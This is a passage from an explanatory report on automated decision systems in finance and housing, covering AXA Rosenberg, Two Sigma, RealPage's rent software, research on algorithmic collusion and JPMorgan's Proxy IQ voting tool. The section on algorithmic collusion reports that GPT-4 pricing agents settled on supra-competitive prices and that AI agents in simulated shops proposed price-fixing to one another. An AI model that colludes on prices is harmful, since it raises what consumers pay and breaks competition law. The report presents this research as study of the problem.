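Regulators have also pursued companies that allegedly claimed automation they did not have. Investors care whether the automation is real because software can handle a thousand extra orders at little cost, while a company that relies on people has to pay for their time.

In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq, over its disclosures about a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. It also found that Presto had failed to disclose that an earlier version ran on another company's technology. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's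 cooperation and weak finances.

The allegations against Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping-app start-up called Nate, are more serious. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud, and the SEC sued him. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases in the app, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering the orders by hand. They say the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in 2023, and according to prosecutors its investors lost nearly everything.

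## AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma: who can see and change an investment model

Zillow's managers raised the prices a model had produced. At an investment firm that trades using a model, a person can change the model itself, and the resulting portfolios may look no different from anyone else's. Clients of two American firms lost money this way. AXA Rosenberg's founder hid a programming mistake, and prosecutors say a Two Sigma researcher secretly altered his own models.

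The people who lost money were clients, who, unlike shareholders, cannot vote for the firm's directors. Clients can usually withdraw their money if they learn that something is wrong. American law also requires an investment adviser to act in its clients' interests and tell them all important facts.

### How a quantitative fund decides what to hold

A quantitative fund uses software to choose its investments, typically in five steps:

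1. The software collects data, such as share prices, company accounts and news.
2. Forecasting models estimate how well each share will do.
3. A risk model estimates how far each share could move, and which shares are likely to move together.
4. An optimiser weighs the forecasts against the risks and calculates how much of each share to hold.
5. Trading software compares this target with the current portfolio and sends orders for the difference.

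People choose the data, write the models and set the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside them. They may never consider an individual purchase. A simple optimiser gives each possible holding a score:

score = forecast × holding − ½ × caution × risk² × holding²

The forecast gain raises the score and the risk lowers it. "Caution" is a parameter that the firm chooses. The score is highest when

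holding = forecast ÷ (caution × risk²)

If someone halves the caution parameter, every holding doubles. The trading software then sends hundreds of ordinary-looking orders, although nobody has decided to buy any particular share.

Risk figures have an even larger effect, because the formula squares them. Suppose a fund is considering a group of airline shares. Their risk from industry-wide events, such as a jump in fuel prices, is 20%, and their risk from events at individual airlines is 5%. The squares of these figures add up to 400 + 25 = 425. Suppose that at this level of risk the optimiser puts 1% more of the fund into airlines than the benchmark, the share index the client measures the fund against.

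Now suppose the industry risk reaches the optimiser as 0.20, the decimal form of 20%, and the optimiser reads it as 0.20%. The total falls from 425 to about 25, and the extra holding rises from 1% to 17%. Other limits would probably stop a real fund well before 17%, but it would still take far more industry risk than anyone intended.

### The error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, which managed money for institutions, made a mistake of this kind. Barr Rosenberg, a pioneer of quantitative investing, had co-founded the group and written the original version of its model. He chaired the group and owned or controlled 21% of it. The Barr Rosenberg Research Center, a separate company in the group, maintained the model, and the group's investment companies used only that model to choose investments.

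The research centre introduced a new risk model in April 2007. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers wrote the code that connected it to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model sent decimals and others sent percentages, and the code failed to convert the decimals. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to "common factor" risks, which affect many shares at once, such as industry or country risks. Nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and the centre's pre-launch simulations did not reveal the error.

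The error went unnoticed for more than two years. In June 2009 an employee working on the next version of the risk model compared it with the existing one, got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. He wanted to fix it immediately. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) found that Rosenberg instead told him and his colleagues to wait for the new version and keep quiet. When the employee asked whether the group's chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

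A team in London was already looking for the cause of clients' complaints. It reported to the chief investment officer and discussed its tests with the same employee, who had been ordered not to reveal what he had found. By August the team was getting close to the cause, and in early September some of the research staff admitted there was an error. Later that month the group's investment committee approved a change that corrected the error in American portfolios, though some members did not know they were approving a correction. The research centre fixed the other portfolios by early November.

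The board met several times in the second half of 2009 to discuss the model's poor performance. In early October a director asked about mistakes in the model, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" ones. The group's chief executive learned of the error only in late November, when another employee at the research centre felt compelled to tell him. By then the centre had finished fixing it.

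An internal investigation lasted until mid-March 2010. The group told the SEC about the error on 31 March, at the end of the day SEC examiners arrived at its offices. It told clients on 15 April, almost ten months after the discovery. In its letter to clients, quoted in Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*, the firm admitted that staff had not reported the matter in a "complete and timely manner".

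### Why the error looked like ordinary poor performance

A client judges a fund mostly by its returns, and luck affects returns so much that a moderate error is hard to detect. Suppose a fund typically does 4 percentage points better or worse than its benchmark in a year by chance, and a hidden error costs it 1 point a year. After two years the error has cost 2 points, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 6 points in either direction. The client would need 64 years of returns before the expected shortfall reached two standard deviations, a common threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

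AXA Rosenberg's error also coincided with the financial crisis, so bad results were easy to attribute to the crisis. In July 2009, a month after the discovery, the firm told a client that market volatility was to blame. In August it told a mutual fund client that the model's controls on common factor risks were working.

The portfolios gave clients a better clue than the returns did. Some clients noticed that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, and complained. But an optimiser may favour an industry because the forecasts for it are strong, so a large holding does not prove that the software is faulty. To tell a fault from a strong forecast, someone had to see which risk figures the optimiser was using.

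At AXA Rosenberg, only Rosenberg and an informal "micro group" of trusted employees, none with compliance duties, had full access to the model and its code. Executives outside the group saw the same disappointing returns as the clients and relied on the research centre to explain them. The chief executive had the formal authority to order a correction, but he had no reason to use it until somebody told him about the error. Rosenberg's real authority came from his knowledge of the model, reinforced by his chairmanship, his stake and his standing as founder.

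The London team had nearly found the error by testing the model, even while the person who could have explained it kept silent. This suggests that secrecy was a bigger obstacle than complexity.

Measuring the damage took a lot of work even afterwards. Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy, estimated how much extra common factor risk each portfolio had carried each month, calculated the effect on its return, and assumed that the client would have reinvested the difference. The losses came to $216,806,864 across 608 of the group's 1,421 portfolios, an average of about $357,000 each.

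The AXA Rosenberg companies agreed to pay that full amount to the clients, plus a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million himself and accepted a ban from the industry. Neither he nor the companies admitted or denied the findings. The SEC (2012) later called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against a former senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and who cooperated with the investigation.

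### Changes to approved models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a quantitative investment firm in New York, had a process for approving new models but kept the parameters for some of them in a database that many employees could change freely. Staff warned about this, and the firm took four years to deal with it, according to the SEC's January 2025 case against the firm, summarised in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

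The SEC accuses Jian Wu, a researcher who joined Two Sigma in 2018 and rose to senior vice president, of exploiting the gap. *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly changed at least 14 models he had created or helped create. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely repeat the forecasts of the firm's other models.

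Changing one parameter could have this effect. Suppose a new model is meant to add only what the firm's other models have missed, so it subtracts what they already predict. The parameter sets how much it subtracts. At 1, the model contributes only new information, while at 0 it mostly repeats what the others have found. Changing the parameter does not alter the rest of the code or the name on the approval form.

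Repeated forecasts distort a portfolio because the firm counts the same forecast twice. A fund might, for example, give four models equal weight. If one predicts that a share will beat the market by 4% and the other three predict no difference, the average forecast is 1%. If one of those three is then replaced by a copy of the first model, the average rises to 2%. With the simple optimiser described above, the fund would hold twice as much of the share, although nobody had learned anything new about the company.

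A copy of a successful model also tends to look successful, which can benefit the researcher credited with it. Prosecutors say Wu's aim was higher pay. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he also tested his models on data that was misleading about how they would perform after release. His pay for 2022 was about $23 million, compared with the $2.8 million he says he received for 2021. Prosecutors say he spent part of the 2022 pay on a Manhattan apartment, and that when the firm uncovered the changes, he made more changes to hide what he had done.

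The SEC puts the harm to certain clients at $165 million or more. Two Sigma had given investors a figure of about $170 million in October 2023. It repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The firm bore the total of $255 million, about 11 times what Wu earned in 2022. It had received warnings about its database long before the losses.

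In September 2025 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive. They would still have to prove their allegations at trial. The SEC sued him on the same day, seeking repayment of his gains, a penalty and a ban from working for investment advisers.

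In a New York court filing in December 2023, Wu had sought the names of employees who had discussed him with investors and journalists, so that he could sue those employees for defamation. He denied causing the losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. He also blamed a feud between the firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, which Two Sigma had disclosed as a material risk earlier that year.

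The SEC's case against Two Sigma supports part of this account, because it shows that many people could change parameters and that the firm knew it. Weak controls would not excuse Wu if he lied about what his models did. But if unapproved changes were as common as he claims, prosecutors may find it harder to prove that he meant to deceive anyone, and Two Sigma's clients were exposed to changes by more than one researcher.

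### Which controls failed

Four controls could have limited the losses at both firms. Separation of duties prevents the person who builds a model from approving it or changing it alone. A change log records who changed what and when. Independent validation means that someone who did not build the model tests it. Escalation means passing a problem up to people with the authority to act on it.

| Control | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
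|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | A small group under the founder had sole access to the full code | Many employees could change stored parameters |
| Change log | After the case, a consultant had to review how the firm recorded errors and kept old versions of its code | Alleged changes continued for 21 months |
| Independent validation | Nobody independently checked the code that contained the error | The firm approved models, but Wu allegedly changed them after release |
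| Escalation | Staff told the founder, who ordered them to keep quiet | Staff warned the firm, which took four years to act |

Too few people at AXA Rosenberg could see its investment model, while Two Sigma let too many people change its models. A firm can avoid both problems by letting validators and risk staff read everything and requiring a second person to approve any change.

AXA Rosenberg's written escalation policy required staff to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any control failure that caused a loss of $25,000 or more. The eventual loss was more than $200 million. Employees who obeyed Rosenberg, the chairman, broke this policy. The firm also told clients that its investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. The settlement required the firm to set up an anonymous channel for reporting violations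 to a group-wide compliance committee.

At Two Sigma, someone could edit a model after a validator had approved it, so the version in use might not be the one approved. The firm could set its trading system to run only versions that a second person has approved, including their parameters. This would slow research down, and some parameters need frequent updating as markets change. For those, the firm could approve a range in advance and alert someone outside the research team when a value falls outside it.

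### What American supervisors expect

Banking supervisors call this model risk, the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. From 2011 the main American guidance on it was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

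The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is looser than SR 11-7. A consultancy's summary, Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, says it keeps the core of SR 11-7 but lets banks fit their validation and governance more closely to the risk each model poses. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

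The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though it covers other AI models, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by Patomak, another consultancy. It therefore applies to a bank's conventional forecasting model but not to an AI agent that the bank asks to adjust that model's parameters.

None of this guidance is addressed to AXA Rosenberg or Two Sigma, which the SEC supervised as investment advisers. An SEC rule requires advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the law on investment advisers. The rule does not mention models, but the SEC found that AXA Rosenberg's research centre had broken it by failing to control how staff developed, tested and changed its code. Advisers have less detailed instructions than banks, but the SEC can penalise them for weak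 controls.

### Many portfolios on one platform

AXA Rosenberg's mistake affected 608 portfolios because they all depended on the same code. Far more money depends on Aladdin, the software that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, uses for its own portfolios and sells to insurers, pension funds and other asset managers. The Financial Times counted $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform in 2020, from only about a third of its clients. That figure is old. It measures the assets that Aladdin helps people monitor or manage, which is very different from the money that BlackRock controls.

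Aladdin mainly reports on an investor's combined holdings, estimating, for example, how much they would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point. It also handles orders and can block one that breaks a rule the investor has set, such as a cap on lending to a single company. The investor's own managers or models decide what to buy. An error in Aladdin's risk figures would therefore usually change a portfolio only by influencing someone's decision, whereas AXA Rosenberg's optimiser used the faulty figures directly.

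That protection is weaker if investors tie their decisions closely to the figures. Suppose ten funds, each with $100 billion, have to keep their estimated risk at or below 10%, and the model they share raises its estimate from 8% to 12%. To get back to 10% by moving into cash, each fund has to sell a sixth of its investments, or about $167 billion in total. Prices fall, the model may raise its estimate again, and the funds may have to sell more. If the funds had used different models, some would probably have sold later or not at all.

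Many quantitative funds lost heavily over three days in August 2007, while the wider market moved much less, and then prices largely rebounded. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued that one or more large funds had probably sold quickly, moving prices against other funds with similar holdings. This supports the worry that similar models can produce similar trades. But the funds had generally built their models separately, so investors can act alike without sharing a platform.

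Investors who share a model do not have to act alike either. A life insurer that has to make payments in 30 years and a fund whose clients can withdraw tomorrow may see the same estimate and sensibly do different things. In the example above, a fund with a 15% limit would not have to sell, and might buy from those that did. Some investors also check Aladdin's estimates against other models. The danger depends on how many investors combine the same estimates with similar limits, which the total assets on the platform cannot show. A direct test would compare the trades of Aladdin's users during a sell-off with those of similar investors who do not use it, but most investors do not publish their daily trades.

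## RealPage: rents set by a shared pricing system

RealPage, a Texas software company, sells landlords a program that recommends apartment rents every day. Like Aladdin, the program serves many competing firms. In August 2024 the U.S. Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords had used its software to share private data and avoid competing on rent. Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* reports that the Department estimated RealPage's share of the American market for such software at about 80%, and that the company called the allegations "baseless".

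### How the software reached a rent

RealPage sold several versions of the program. RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) and the definitions in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describe roughly the following process:

1. The landlord supplies data about its own building, including signed rents, discounts, enquiries, applications and the dates when leases end.
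2. For each floor plan, a group of similar apartments, the software forecasts how many people will apply and how many tenants will renew.
3. It compares this demand with the number of apartments coming free, which determines whether the rent should rise, fall or stay the same.
4. It uses rents from other buildings to estimate how strongly demand responds to price, and therefore how large the change should be.
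5. Preset limits cap the change from the previous day's recommendation, and the result goes to the property manager.

The lawsuits mostly concern RealPage's use of rents from other buildings. RealPage said that it used only combined, anonymous figures and that no landlord could see a competitor's actual rents. It also said that customers could turn off the use of competitors' private data, according to *Data Debate*, an article from the University of Florida's business school. But that data could greatly change the recommended rent. The Justice Department cited a RealPage executive who told a landlord that competitor data might reveal room for a "$50 increase instead of a $10 increase" in a day.

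A landlord cares what its competitors charge because tenants can move. Suppose a building rents 96 of its 100 apartments at $2,000 a month and collects $192,000. If it alone raises the rent to $2,100, it might keep only 90 tenants and collect $189,000. If every building nearby makes the same increase, tenants have fewer cheap alternatives, so it might keep 94 and collect $197,400. The increase pays only if competitors make it too, and software that recommends rents to all of them could lead them to do so without the landlords contacting each other.

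### Accepting and refusing a price

A landlord could have its manager review each recommendation, or could turn on Auto Accept, a setting that applied recommendations without review if they met conditions such as a maximum daily rise or fall in rent.

According to the Justice Department's complaint, managers who reviewed prices themselves found it easier to accept RealPage's recommendations than to reject them. They could accept all of the day's recommendations at once, but to keep the previous day's rent or enter their own, they had to give a business reason. A RealPage pricing adviser could question that reason and raise it with the manager's superior.

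This extra work makes acceptance rates hard to interpret. Suppose a manager receives 30 recommendations and disagrees with six. If each refusal takes 15 minutes to justify and discuss, refusing all six takes an hour and a half. She may contest only the worst two. Her recorded acceptance rate would then be 93%, although she agreed with only 80% of the recommendations.

Estimates of how often landlords accepted the recommendations vary. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. In answers from October 2022, RealPage called it "common and expected" for a landlord to follow 80–95% of them over time, and warned that following 100% might be a sign of ineffective use. The government plaintiffs claimed only that landlords accepted them most of the time.

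In June 2024, two months before the Justice Department sued, RealPage (2024) said that customers had "100% discretion" over recommendations, were never punished for declining them, and accepted them at widely varying rates "far lower" than critics had alleged. This is hard to reconcile with the 80–95% figure, unless the company was counting something different. For example, a landlord might accept most daily prices for new tenants but negotiate most renewals.

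Even an accurate acceptance rate would not measure the software's influence. A manager who planned to charge $1,900, saw a recommendation of $2,000 and settled on $1,960 would count as having rejected it, even though the rent was $60 higher than planned. Another manager may accept 90% of the recommendations because they match what she would have charged anyway. The best evidence would come from comparing similar buildings where rejecting a recommendation took different amounts of effort.

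### Who decided the rent

The owner of a building has the formal authority to set its rents. Many owners delegate this to a property manager such as Greystar, one of the largest in the United States, whose staff use RealPage's software. RealPage had no legal right to set anyone's rent, and the manager could always reject the price it recommended.

RealPage had data from competing buildings that the manager couldn't see, so when it recommended $2,060 she couldn't check whether $2,000 would have been better. Its price also took effect with little or no work, whereas she had to explain any price of her own. A manager who is busy, unsure and answerable for vacant apartments will often accept the recommendation. Her formal authority was the same as before the landlord bought the software, but real authority had moved to the people who designed the recommendations and made them laborious to refuse.

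RealPage presented its tool's influence on landlords' pricing decisions as a benefit. The Kentucky Attorney General's 2025 complaint quotes the company as saying that the tool "helps curb" landlords' instincts to cut rents sharply, or hold them too long, when the market is weak. One of the algorithm's developers told ProPublica that leasing agents had "too much empathy".

Owners may have welcomed the obstacles to refusing a recommended rent. Leasing staff can fill a building quickly by giving discounts, which makes their own jobs easier at the owner's expense. If they have to justify every departure from the recommended rent, the owner gains some control over them, though it also relies more on RealPage. The obstacles could therefore have been an ordinary remedy for a principal-agent problem, in addition to any effect on competition.

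Owners and managers also still decided whether to use the software, whether to turn on Auto Accept, and how many vacancies to tolerate in exchange for higher rents. RealPage's example of a sensible override is from Hurricane Harvey in 2017, when many Houston landlords capped their rents because displaced households needed apartments. But a flood gives managers an obvious reason to distrust a pricing model, and they are much less likely to question a rent that is 3% too high under normal conditions.

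### The federal settlement

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. It includes a court-appointed monitor, but no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The settlement's main rules limit the data RealPage can use and how it can encourage landlords to accept a price.

| Part of the software | Rule under the settlement |
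|---|---|
| Daily recommendations | No private data from other owners' buildings, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack enough history of their own |
| Training the models | Other owners' data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Geography | Models trained on such data cannot pick out effects in any area smaller than a state |
| Auto Accept | Each user must set its own limits, including the largest rise or fall in rent |
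| Caps on daily changes | The cap on increases must equal the cap on decreases |
| Refusing a price | RealPage cannot prohibit, discourage or impede refusals, or reward landlords for accepting |

The settlement still lets landlords have the software set rents automatically, as long as they choose the limits themselves. A landlord that sets very wide limits delegates as much as before, but it can no longer say that it left RealPage's setting unchanged.

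The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stricter enforcement, asked in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) how limits on data would stop RealPage from recommending rents above the market level. It pointed out that the Justice Department itself had alleged that recommendations raised rents even when landlords didn't accept them. If that is right, making refusal easier solves only part of the problem. The government replied that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement, as Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* reported on 19 May 2026.

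### Landlords' settlements and new state laws

In the federal case, the landlords have paid far more than RealPage. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 landlords and managers pay $359.9 million. They deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

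IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* puts the lawyers' fees at about $120 million. It reports that roughly $222 million will remain after these fees and other approved deductions, but before the cost of administering claims. Each renter's share depends partly on an estimated overcharge of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. These estimates are used to divide the settlement money, and no court has found that landlords overcharged anyone by those amounts.

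Governments have reached separate agreements with some of the same companies:

- Greystar settled with the Justice Department and paid $7 million to a group of states. It also agreed not to use RealPage to set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.
- LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed in June 2026 to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.
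- Two more landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia a total of $9.3 million, as Monterose (2026), in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*, reported in September.

North Carolina and the renters in Tennessee were still pursuing their cases against RealPage in late 2026, after the federal settlement. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* describes negotiations over a possible settlement with the renters. The judge refused to let state attorneys general join the talks but said he would consider their objections to the settlement's terms.

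Some states have also changed the law. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data and recommends prices. RealPage challenged it in court as a restriction on free speech, arguing that it applied even to recommendations based on public information. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends, so the obstacles to refusing a price can matter legally as well as commercially.

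### Can algorithms raise prices without an agreement?

The RealPage cases depend on an alleged agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and the Justice Department argued that landlords had made one by exchanging data through RealPage. The law generally allows competitors to watch each other's prices and independently keep their own high, which economists call tacit collusion. Pricing software might make that easier, even if each firm buys its own program and shares no data.

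Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) tested the possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market with two sellers, each using a simple learning program. The program kept a running estimate of how much each price would earn over time, given the last prices that both sellers had charged. It usually chose the best-looking price, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimates from the resulting profit. The researchers measured the outcome as

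profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means that the sellers together earn as much as a monopolist would. The two programs typically reached between 70% and 90%, and averaged about 85% in the main experiment. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and after several rounds both returned to the high price. This punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, and nobody had programmed the sellers to use it.

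The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, in a market where costs and demand were stable. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the result would depend on how well the simulation matched the firm's real competitors. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how this type of program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

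The program's design also affects the prices it sets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that programs that learned only from the price they had charged reached high prices, while programs that also calculated what other prices would have earned ended up close to competitive prices. A firm's engineers could therefore affect whether it charges collusive prices through a technical choice they might not think to show a lawyer.

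In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2020) studied margins at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both had adopted the software but did not change if only one had. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other.

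If the software had simply set better prices, it should also have helped stations with no nearby competitors, so the pattern points to weaker competition. But the researchers inferred from prices which stations had adopted the software, and they could not inspect the programs. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought their software from the same supplier, which would make the case more like RealPage's.

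Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had versions of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market like Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, the model received recent prices and profits along with its own earlier notes, and chose a new price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When one set of instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

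The models' notes often contained concerns about starting a price war, and AI agents running simulated shops have proposed price-fixing to one another. However, most of the pricing experiments involved two sellers using the same model in a simplified market, and a real firm's competitors may use different software or none. The sensitivity to wording is also worrying because an employee who writes an innocent-looking instruction may raise the firm's prices without knowing it.

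The most relevant study of rents themselves is by Calder-Wang and Kim, who combined records of which landlords had adopted pricing software with Moody's data on rents across the United States. Landlords with the software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak. This partly supports RealPage's statement that its software often recommends reductions. However, Calder-Wang and Kim found that the overall pattern of rents fitted coordination better than independent pricing, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment.

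In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost at about $70 a month. The estimates differ because they depend heavily on an economic model of what rents would have been under competition, which nobody can observe.

### Liability for prices that nobody chose

A landlord can be liable for rents that a program calculated and no manager picked, if licensing the software and supplying data amounts to joining an unlawful agreement. Someone at the firm chose that arrangement, though possibly as a routine software purchase. If a firm's own program instead learns to avoid undercutting competitors, there may be no agreement to prosecute under current federal law.

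Shareholders may well have gained from the arrangement. If a landlord rents out 10,000 apartments at $1,800 a month, and 2% of that, or $36, is an unlawful overcharge, it collects an extra $4.3 million a year, or about $30 million over the seven years covered by the renters' settlement. The 41 settling companies are paying an average of $8.8 million each. A landlord could therefore pay a settlement and still profit from the overcharge, though the comparison is only illustrative because the companies vary greatly in size and deny overcharging anyone.

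The shareholders who benefited from any higher rents may not be the ones who pay for the settlement. The settling companies include three large listed landlords, Camden Property Trust, Equity Residential and Mid-America Apartment Communities. Someone who owned their shares in 2019 and sold in 2022 kept any benefit, while someone who bought in 2025 shares the cost. The private-equity firm Thoma Bravo has owned RealPage since 2021, so the public cannot buy RealPage's shares or vote on its directors.

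An unlawful gain is also harder for a board to notice than a loss. Knight's directors could not have missed a $460 million loss, but a landlord's directors would have seen rising revenue and probably credited the managers. To find the problem, a director would have had to ask why the new software was performing so well and whose data it used.

Some owners did protect themselves. The law firm Taft's *RealPage Saga Continues* mentions a defendant that the plaintiffs released because its contract with RealPage prohibited the use of private pricing data. The Justice Department's July 2026 settlement with Willow Bridge, a Dallas property manager, takes a similar approach. If Willow Bridge uses another firm's pricing software, it must accept a monitor unless it obtains a certificate that the product follows the limits on competitors' data. The certificate would not show whether the software had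 learned on its own to keep rents high.

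## JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and the automation of shareholder voting

Voting is one of the few powers shareholders have over a board, but people who invest through a fund rarely use it. The fund's manager votes for them, often with help from a proxy adviser, a firm that researches shareholder votes and recommends how to cast them. In January 2026, news broke that the asset-management arm of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, was replacing proxy advisers with Proxy IQ, an AI tool it had built, for its votes at American companies. Fund managers have little time to question each recommended vote, much as property managers who used RealPage's software had little time to question each recommended rent.

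### Too many votes to study

JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 shareholder meetings in 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). Its stewardship team, which handles voting and talks to companies about how they are run, had 31 members at the end of that year.

If each member worked 1,800 hours a year and spent them all studying ballots, the team would have about 33 minutes per proposal. But many companies hold their meetings in the spring. If 60% of the proposals came up within three months, a team working 40-hour weeks would have 16 minutes for each, or just over two and a half hours per company. That would have to include reading the proxy statement, which can run to 100 pages or more.

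JPMorgan does not divide its time evenly among votes. Most items are routine, such as reappointing an auditor, and the firm's 1,000 or more investment professionals share the work. Before Tesla's 2025 meeting, stewardship staff and portfolio managers held four discussions with the company about a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion to its chief executive, and then voted for it. Time spent on Tesla can't be spent on other companies, such as a mid-sized manufacturer in Japan. JPMorgan therefore needs a way to choose which votes deserve attention, and whoever designs it has a lot of influence over the votes that nobody examines.

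### Index funds and their votes

An index fund buys shares by formula. If a company makes up 2% of an index, the fund keeps about 2% of its money in that company, however badly the company is run. But people still have to decide how to vote the shares.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run most of the largest index funds. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), estimated that the three together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Investing by rule has therefore given a few stewardship teams a large share of the votes.

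Those teams have little financial reason to study each company closely. If an index fund owns 5% of a company and careful research before a vote raises the company's value by $10 million, the fund's investors gain $500,000. At an annual fee of 0.05%, the manager earns an extra $250 a year, and rival funds that track the same index benefit without paying for the research. Managers do have other reasons to vote carefully, because pension funds and other large clients compare their voting records.

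*US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) found that 50 managers backed an average of 95.6% of management's resolutions in 2025. The ten largest, which include JPMorgan and the three index-fund managers, were more supportive than the other 40. They may be satisfied with the companies, have settled their objections privately before the vote, or lack the time to look for problems.

JPMorgan is better placed than most index-fund managers to do its own research. It reports $4.25 trillion under active management and only $0.59 trillion in passive funds, so its portfolio managers already follow many of the companies they vote on and can also sell the shares.

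### Voting by default

Proxy advisers offered a way to handle all these votes long before AI did. The two largest, ISS and Glass Lewis, have an estimated 90% of the market, according to Winston Taylor's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors*. Besides research, they sell software that transmits votes. A manager can have the software fill in each ballot as the adviser recommends and submit it unless someone changes it before the deadline. Critics call this "robo-voting" when managers almost never change the ballots.

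The practice is common, especially among smaller funds. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Funds with more to gain from their own research, such as those with large holdings, voted more independently. In 2018 the American Council for Capital Formation, a pro-business group critical of proxy advisers, counted 175 managers, with over $5 trillion in combined assets, that had voted with ISS at least 95% of the time. John Matsusaka and Chong Shu estimated in *Robo-voting* (2024) that about a third of mutual funds robo-voted in 2021. Most of these followed ISS, but some followed the company's management.

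A high rate of agreement can exaggerate an adviser's influence. Suppose ISS sides with the board on 92 of 100 items, and a manager votes the same way on those. She studies the other eight carefully and agrees with ISS on four. Her agreement rate is 96%, enough to put her among the 175, although she rejected half of the recommendations that went against the board. Some managers also pay an adviser to apply their own guidelines, so an automatic vote may still follow a policy the manager chose.

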